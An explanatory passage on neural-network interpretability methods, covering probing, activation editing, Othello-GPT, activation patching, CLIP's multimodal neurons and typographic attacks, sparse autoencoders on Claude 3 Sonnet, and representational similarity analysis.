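Let h be an activation vector and d a direction of length one, so that h·d is how far the vector extends along it. Removing the direction gives

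h − (h·d)d

which turns the dog's vector into (0, 0, 1). Adding a chosen amount α of the direction gives h + αd. Copying gives one input the reading that another input produced:

h_B + (h_A·d − h_B·d)d

For example, a teapot with the vector (1, 0, 5) has a reading of 0.6 along the animal direction. Replacing that with the dog's reading of 5 adds 4.4 units along the same direction and produces (3.64, 3.52, 5). Researchers can also copy the whole vector.

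| Intervention | Result that would support use | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | The network gets worse at tasks that need the property | Remove the same number of random directions |
| Adding | The answers change to ones that fit the new value | Compare with no edit and with a random direction |
| Copying | The output changes to what the other input calls for | Copy the whole state at the same place |

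### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the first method on BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used from BERT's vectors, and repeated this with new probes until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT fill in the hidden words from the vectors that remained. Before the removal, its accuracy was 57.0% on the set of sentences used for the first three rows and 57.7% on the set used for the others.

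| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name, such as person | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
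| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

BERT evidently relies on parts of speech, since removing information about them hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries were about as easy to read from the network, yet removing information about them had little effect. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing information about where phrases start raised its accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries.

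The first row shows why the random control is necessary. The procedure removed so many directions that almost nothing was left, and removing random directions did just as much harm. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but the evidence is weak. Even with the word visible, accuracy was 7.1% after removing the relations and 12.3% after removing random directions.

Removing one property can also remove others that are correlated with it. To check, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy rose to 66.5%, higher than before the removal. This suggests that the removal destroyed little else that mattered, but a hidden word's part of speech is a strong hint, so some recovery was likely anyway. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the method removes only what a linear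 probe can read, and later layers might still use the same information in another form.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues' 2018 method, which found that a classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines, estimates what adding a direction would do without making the edit. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activation vectors. The direction v at right angles to the boundary is the concept activation vector. For each photograph of a zebra, the researcher then computes

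S = ∇f(h) · v

where f is the network's score for "zebra" and ∇f(h) is its gradient at the photograph's activation vector. A positive S means that a tiny step towards "stripes" would raise the score. The method reports the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, and repeats the procedure with different random pictures to rule out chance results.

The result counts only whether the concept raises each zebra score, not by how much, so a concept that raises every score by a negligible amount gets 100%. The direction may also represent something that appears alongside stripes in the example pictures, rather than the stripes themselves.

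The method is also vulnerable to the same kind of attack as a classifier. Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge showed in 2021 that small, calculated changes to the example pictures, with no change to the network, could make stripes appear unimportant for zebras, or polka dots appear important. The example pictures pass through the network's layers like any other input, so an attacker who alters them can move their activation vectors and change the direction that the researcher learns.

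### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a network uses what a probe finds concerns a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from where it was played.

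Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network with 8 layers on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 symbols, one for each square where a disc was placed, and the network learned to predict the next symbol. Its input did not include a description of the board, the fact that C4 is next to B4, or the colours of the discs.

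On new games, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. On games that did begin with C5, this copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. With one extra layer, the best probe misclassified 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

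To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. They chose a square, say a white disc on E6, and changed the activation vector x step by step until the probe read the disc as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss with the edited board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. The same calculation is used to make adversarial examples, but here it changes an internal state to alter the probe's output. After an edit to one layer, the next layer partly restored the old board from information the edit had not changed, so they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

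Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues took as many of the network's highest-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board with the edit and 2.68 without it. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 is about one wrong move for every 17 boards.

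They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these boards, so it must have computed them from the edited state. This is strong evidence that the network uses that state to choose moves.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares each prediction depended on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate good play. Li and colleagues describe this procedure as a generalisation of concept activation vectors, which use only a linear estimate of the effect.

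### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept, whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy. When classifying discs as black or white, linear probes had reached 75.0% and non-linear probes 98.7%.

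Suppose the value along a direction is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no single direction identifies black discs correctly on both. A non-linear probe can compute the colour by combining this value with whose turn it is.

The right directions made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the direction for "mine", without any step-by-step search. The network's moves then averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

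Other parts of the network fit the same description. Some components in its layers attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also has a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting that direction for one of those discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network apparently uses this distinction too.

So Othello-GPT had a concept close to the one the researchers first looked for, but not the same. "Mine" and "yours" divide the discs on any given board into the same two groups as "black" and "white", but a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. "Mine" and "yours" are more convenient for a network that has to predict moves for both players, because the same rule applies on every turn. The concept is still a human one, as players also think about their own discs and their opponent's. A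 researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not track the discs at all.

### One board or many local rules?

Later studies suggest that Othello-GPT works less uniformly than a person, who usually keeps one board in mind and applies the same rule everywhere on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then working out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues had found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board. The network may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. It still used the board there, since edits in the second half of the game worked almost as well as before, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them.

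The first step also seems to consist of many local rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work that traced how the network flips discs to individual units. One unit becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This rule is usually right, and later layers correct its mistakes. It does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. If the network works mainly this way, it has a usable representation of the board without a general concept of trapping discs.

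Cao and colleagues found that the network followed the rules well but not perfectly. The probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and also distinguish moves to an occupied square, moves that trapped nothing and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The researchers did not test whether the network uses these distinctions.

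How the network was trained also matters. Cao and colleagues report a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the network trained on championship games treats the same board differently depending on which moves led to it. It predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

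Two studies from 2025 support different conclusions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board. They matched these features to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models that play legal moves would use the board in a new task. After further training on small sets of made-up answers, the models did not extend those answers in a way consistent with the board. By Evans's standard, which requires that a thinker can use a concept in new combinations, this is a more serious shortcoming than an occasional illegal move.

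Part of the board is also easy to work out without understanding the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with predictions that assume no disc changes colour. Those predictions require only a record of who played where and when, so only accuracy above their level is evidence that the network computes the colour changes. The evidence for a board was strongest for the labels "mine" and "yours".

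### Copying a state and waking a dormant route

Activation patching copies activations that a network produced on one input into its run on another. For example, researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

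Researchers often want to find a single direction within a component. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until copying activations along it has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can succeed with a direction the network does not normally use.

The paper's simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the three values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, because the output is not computed from it. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

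An input of 3 gives the vector (3, 0, 3), and an input of 7 gives (7, 0, 7). Copying from the second into the first along the direction halfway between the first two axes changes (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, exactly what an input of 7 gives, although the third value hasn't changed. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected first value and reached the output through the dormant second value.

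Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers copied internal states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the model's score for the right name relative to the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

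| Where they copied | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one component of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Main stream of activations after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the first row, one direction appears to account for nearly half of the effect, although copying the whole component does nothing useful. Removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminates most of this effect, as expected from a dormant route. In the second row, the direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and further tests supported the view that the model uses it.

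One reply is that the first component might contain two genuine signals for name order that cancel each other out, so that copying only one reveals it. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt it, because such pairs would have to exist in almost every component of this type. They also concede that the distinction between the misleading direction and the working one is artificial in their simple network, where a different choice of axes would make the first look like the second. Wu and colleagues also dispute their interpretation.

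### When a part does more than the whole

Dormant routes are one case of a wider problem with directions that researchers train to have a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that copying along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state, which already includes that direction. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of copying along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the entire state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the entire state only if the others together change the output the opposite way.

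Suppose two inputs produce states that differ by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit along either axis. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Copying along the direction 22.5° from the first axis raises it by 1.207, because it also moves the state along the second axis, where the inputs do not differ at all. The direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. When all pairs of inputs fit this picture, the largest effect of a single direction relative to the whole is

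½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the difference in the states and the direction that the output responds to. At 45°, this gives 1.207.

In one small language model judging film reviews, a learned direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than to make the desired answer as likely as possible. They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole state, because this involves no training. By that standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2 Small had a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for copying the whole state.

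This objection applies less to the Othello edits. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained only to read the board, not to change the network's moves.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Researchers also use copying to test whether a network follows a whole algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. For the sentences about Mary and John, one algorithm first works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to pick the name. The researchers match the network's states to the algorithm's steps. They then copy the state for one step from another input and check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change.

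Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. Passing the test with such a mapping is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no information about the input is lost. A complex enough mapping can then identify the input from the state, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose a new state that makes the network give the required answer.

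The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also found matches in networks that could not. With a flexible non-linear mapping, language models of every size tested matched the ABAB algorithm 100% of the time while their weights were still random. Models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned the task, even when fully trained, yet the researchers could still fit them to the algorithm, though less well than the random models. Interventions therefore do not remove the problem of the overly powerful probe.

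One reply is to allow only linear mappings, like the directions in this section. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, the match under a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. They find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally, and linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network answered correctly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a practical reason to prefer linear mappings: if a linear probe can read some information, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. It also notes that, by 2025, researchers had not found a non-linear representation of this causal kind in a large pretrained language model. Othello-GPT, a smaller network, had seemed to contain one until Nanda and colleagues found linear directions for "mine" and "yours".

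Another reply is to test the mapping on cases unlike those it was fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, the match was poor. Their proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new inputs. Li and colleagues trained their probes only on legal games, and their edits still worked on boards that no legal game can produce, which is a demanding test of this kind.

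## Can a network's concepts be found without naming them in advance?

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of and collected examples for. Other methods start from a part of the network, such as a single unit or a direction, and find the inputs that activate it most. A person or a language model then describes what those inputs have in common.

### Matching units to a list

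In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took every unit in an image classifier's convolutional layers and searched a list of 1,197 concepts for the one that matched it best. A unit here is one filter, which produces a map of numbers as it slides across an image. The list included colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, and people had marked where each concept appeared in a set of photographs. The researchers didn't have to guess in advance which concept a unit would match, but they could only find concepts that were on the list.

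For each unit, they found the level that its activations exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image, marked the area above that level, and compared it with the area people had marked for a concept:

IoU = area marked by both / area marked by either

IoU stands for intersection over union, with both areas totaled over many images. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people mark 2,000 pixels as "lamp", and both mark 600 of the same pixels. Together they mark 2,400 different pixels, so the score is 600 / 2,400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best concept if the score was above 0.04.

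When AlexNet, an older classifier, was trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts, units in its early layers mostly matched colours and textures. The last convolutional layer had more units that matched objects and parts of objects, although the training labels named only scenes. For the units in that layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

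The researchers also tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions do. They replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. This rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so training had lined up some concepts with individual units.

Network Dissection still depends on a list of named concepts, though a long one. A unit that detects something not on the list gets a low score, as would a unit that detects a category people have no word for.

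### Units that respond to pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, without starting from a fixed list of concepts. For each unit they examined, they collected the images that activated it most, used gradients to create new images that activated it strongly, and then named the unit.

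One unit in CLIP responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". A unit in GoogLeNet that responded to photographs of faces hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text. The CLIP unit resembles cells that neuroscientists have found in the human brain. One such cell responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

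In a sample of 50 units from one layer, the team could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the remaining 6% made no sense to them.

The images that activate a unit most strongly can give a misleading impression of what it responds to, so the researchers labeled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" unit to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump, and images of his associates, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. The unit seems to measure how closely an image is connected with Trump, rather than just whether he is in it.

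OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspect that CLIP stores this information as a direction or in a more complicated form.

### The apple labeled "iPod"

Units that respond to both objects and words suggest that written words could easily fool the network. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known case, in which CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had added a handwritten "iPod" note.

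Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by printing a short text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the text, CLIP had labeled 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Text added | Label the attack aimed for | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
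| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The researchers had found some of these texts by examining units. A unit that responded to piggy banks also responded to "$", "price" and "cheap", which suggested that adding dollar signs might make CLIP label an image a piggy bank. The attack worked as predicted. Nobody could have made such a prediction about the panda, because the change to that photograph looked like noise and contained nothing people could describe.

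Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, argue that errors caused by features people can describe generally reveal more about a network than errors caused by tiny pixel changes. They used an image generator to design patches that made ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies, and noticed that one patch contained coloured circles. To test whether the circles mattered, they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's top answer changed from "bee", with a probability of 55%, to "fly", with 97%.

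The apple error is evidence that CLIP represents iPods quite abstractly, since the written word looks nothing like the device. The error also shows that this representation affects CLIP's answers. But CLIP's category has a different boundary from ours, because it includes an apple with the word "iPod" next to it. People also connect words with things. In the Stroop effect, for example, they are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. But they do not mistake a paper note for the device it names.

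Part of the error may come from the captions CLIP was given. It had to choose between short captions such as "apple" and "iPod" for a photograph of an apple with a note reading "iPod". Better-worded captions reportedly make such errors much less common, which suggests that CLIP can detect both the fruit and the note. Only an intervention could show which units caused the error.

### Can a single unit hold a concept?

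Many units respond to unrelated things. Goh and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cat heads and cars. Images designed to activate the unit show a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the metal and corners of a car, which suggests that it isn't just detecting something cats and cars share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights.

Single units may respond to several unrelated things because of superposition, which is a likely reason each unit has to help represent several features. The features can still be distinguished by looking at units together. If one unit responds to cats and cars, and another responds to cats and dogs, a picture that activates both probably shows a cat. Some of the combinations in CLIP may have a different cause. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because the network could not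 distinguish these words early in training.

Freiesleben argues from Network Dissection's own results that networks probably do not store human concepts in single units. The best matches that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of only about 0.3, and they do not justify their threshold of 0.04 for a match. If a unit and a concept cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.04 means they share only 8% of each area. Even in the network with the most matches, a large version of ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

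The scores are not as bad as they look, because the method marks only the top 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the total image area, even a unit that marks only that concept can score at most about 0.1.

Freiesleben also cites evidence on whether networks use these units. In a later study by the same group, removing units had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual classes fell by around 8% on average, though the drop reached 50% in one case. He also cites Leavitt and Morcos, who found that discouraging units from responding selectively to particular classes during training could even improve a network's performance.

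These results are evidence against each concept having one unit, but not against the network having the concept. If 37 units together detect airplanes, removing one should do little harm. Freiesleben guesses that removing all 37 would not do much harm either, which would be stronger evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks spread their features over many units, researchers need to look for directions rather than single units, without knowing in advance which directions matter. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and is trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

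For an activation vector x, the autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

It then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, to get an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts w, c, d and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the approximation is from the original vector. The second penalizes the total activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

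The dog and teapot vectors from earlier show how this can produce a feature for "animal". The dog's vector was (3, 4, 1) and the teapot's was (1, 0, 5). Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), as well as (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that b is zero. The autoencoder can build the dog's vector from the first three directions, with activities of 3, 4 and 1, for a total of 8. It can also use 5 units of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 1 unit of (0, 0, 1):

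5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1)

Both sums are exact, but the second has a total activity of only 6, so training favours it. The teapot needs 1 unit of the first direction, 5 of the third, and none of (0.6, 0.8, 0). If other animals resemble the dog, this direction will be active for animals and inactive for most other things. The autoencoder learns it without anyone specifying animals in advance, and a person names it afterwards by looking at what activates it.

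### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on one of Claude's middle layers, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each word or word fragment. The autoencoders' approximations captured at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. For 82% of the features tested, no unit in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so these features were not simply copies of single units.

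To test whether Claude uses the feature, the researchers fixed its activity at ten times the highest value they had recorded. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects behaviour in a way that fits its name. But the activity was far outside its normal range, so the test is weaker evidence of what the feature does when Claude reads an ordinary sentence about the bridge.

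In a test closer to normal conditions, the researchers gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They then turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effect responded to people wanting to be alone and to expressions of sadness. Features for the word "alone" and the phrase "want to be" were also strongly active but had less effect.

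The method also found categories that few researchers would have thought to probe for. One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other mistakes in code, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers raised the feature's activity, Claude invented an error message for working code. When they pushed its activity far below zero on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

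### Do the names fit?

People usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, but the name may not fit the weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues had another language model rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's name, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). The strongest activations matched well, and weaker ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

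Templeton and colleagues reply that strong activations affect behaviour most, and that weak ones may reflect uncertainty or a related idea. However, they had trouble measuring how often a feature is active when its concept is present. A feature could match its name every time it is active and still be inactive in many cases where the concept is present, so these ratings don't show whether it covers the whole category.

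The objective itself can cause a feature to miss cases. Suppose the autoencoder also learns a direction for "dog" that points exactly along the dog's vector, (3, 4, 1). That vector has a length of about 5.1, so one feature with an activity of 5.1 can replace two features whose activities total 6. The "animal" feature then stays inactive for dogs, although the dog's vector extends as far along the animal direction as before, an effect called feature absorption. Someone who looked only at the "animal" feature might conclude that Claude's concept of an animal excludes dogs, when the gap comes from the autoencoder.

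Something similar can happen without an autoencoder. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's unit for the United States generally did not respond to the names of American cities. Those names instead activated units for smaller regions, such as the West Coast.

The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This makes it hard to say how many concepts Claude has for San Francisco, or which autoencoder's set of features is the right one. Each set may be useful at a different level of detail, just as people can think about a city as a whole or about one of its districts.

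Even the largest list was incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimate that isolating a concept that appears once in a billion words or word fragments would require about a billion working features. Only about 12 million of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features were ever active in their check. Claude may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, it might represent New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State.

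### Features in untrained networks

A more basic worry is that the method may find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the right words had been marked in new examples.

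In the largest model, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave the network different random numbers each time the same word appeared. In smaller models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones.

If the word "bridge" always produces similar activations in a random network, an autoencoder can find an easily explained feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, which suggests they were more abstract. The explanation scores did not capture this difference.

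So a good explanation of a feature does not show that training produced it. But Heap and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. The Golden Gate feature is also hard to explain without training, because nothing in random weights would make a network respond similarly to Greek and Chinese sentences about the bridge.

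### Comparison with ordinary probes

If sparse autoencoders find the features that a model uses, those features should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 sets of labeled texts for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on a language model's activation vectors, and other probes on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples.

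The autoencoder probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having them available slightly lowered the average test score. They also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

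One reason may be that the probes used irrelevant features. In a task to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the top eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects used in scientific experiments. On the altered test examples, a probe that used only the most relevant feature did slightly better than one that used all eight.

The comparison suits ordinary probes, because each task starts with a concept that someone has named and labeled. The main purpose of an autoencoder is to find concepts that nobody has labeled. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also used the features to look for misleading patterns and mistakes in the datasets. They found some, but simpler methods gave similar results. They accept that autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

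### Who chased whom?

A list of active features also leaves out how the concepts fit together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that if a sentence's vector is the sum of the vectors for its words, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. A network could avoid this by having separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need a feature for every combination of word and position.

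McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks instead combine each word with its role in a systematic way. In the simplest version, each role has its own place in the vector. If the number for cats is 2 and the number for dogs is 5, "cats chase dogs" gives (2, 5) and "dogs chase cats" gives (5, 2), leaving out the verb. Adding the numbers would give 7 for both. In general, the researchers multiply every entry of a word's vector f by every entry of its role's vector r, add up the results for all the words, and transform the total:

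W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The researchers fitted this formula to the internal vectors of several kinds of network, including seven large language models. When they replaced the original vectors with the formula's, the networks behaved largely as before. They could also edit a model's internal representation of a sentence. After they changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

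The formula also worked for new combinations. Even when it was fitted to examples that never had "scientist" as the subject, it gave suitable vectors for sentences that did. This comes closer to meeting Evans's generality constraint than a fluent answer does, because it suggests that the model uses the same representation of a word in different roles. But the researchers have to propose the words and roles before they fit the formula, so the method tests a structure they already have in mind.

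## Are a network's concepts arranged like human ones?

People think of a trout as more like a dog than like a teapot, because trout and dogs are both animals. A network's concepts are arranged like human ones if they are related to one another in similar ways. To test this, researchers measure how similar each pair of items is for people and for the network, then check whether the two tables of similarities agree. This method, called representational similarity analysis, compares relations rather than parts because no unit in a network corresponds to a particular cell in a brain.

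### A table for three items

Researchers often measure how similar people find things with an odd-one-out task, in which each person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* scores the chosen picture as different from each of the other two, and those two as no different from each other. If ten people see a dog, a trout and a teapot, and seven pick the teapot, two the trout and one the dog, then the dog and the trout are scored as no different in seven cases out of ten, so their similarity is 0.7.

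A common way to measure similarity in a network is to multiply two activation vectors entry by entry and add the products. In the earlier examples, the dog's vector was (3, 4, 1) and the teapot's was (1, 0, 5). If the trout's is (2, 3, 0), the dog and the trout score 6 + 12 + 0 = 18. The table adds a second network, in which the trout's vector is (1, 0, 4), near the teapot's, perhaps because both are shiny. The last column shows the first network again with the third number in every vector tripled.

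| Pair | People | First network | Second network | First network, third number tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and trout | 0.7 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| Dog and teapot | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| Trout and teapot | 0.1 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.975 | −0.68 | −0.02 |

The correlation between columns a and b is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the columns' averages. It is 1 when the columns rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. Shuffling the order of a network's units would change none of these figures, so nobody has to know which unit does what.

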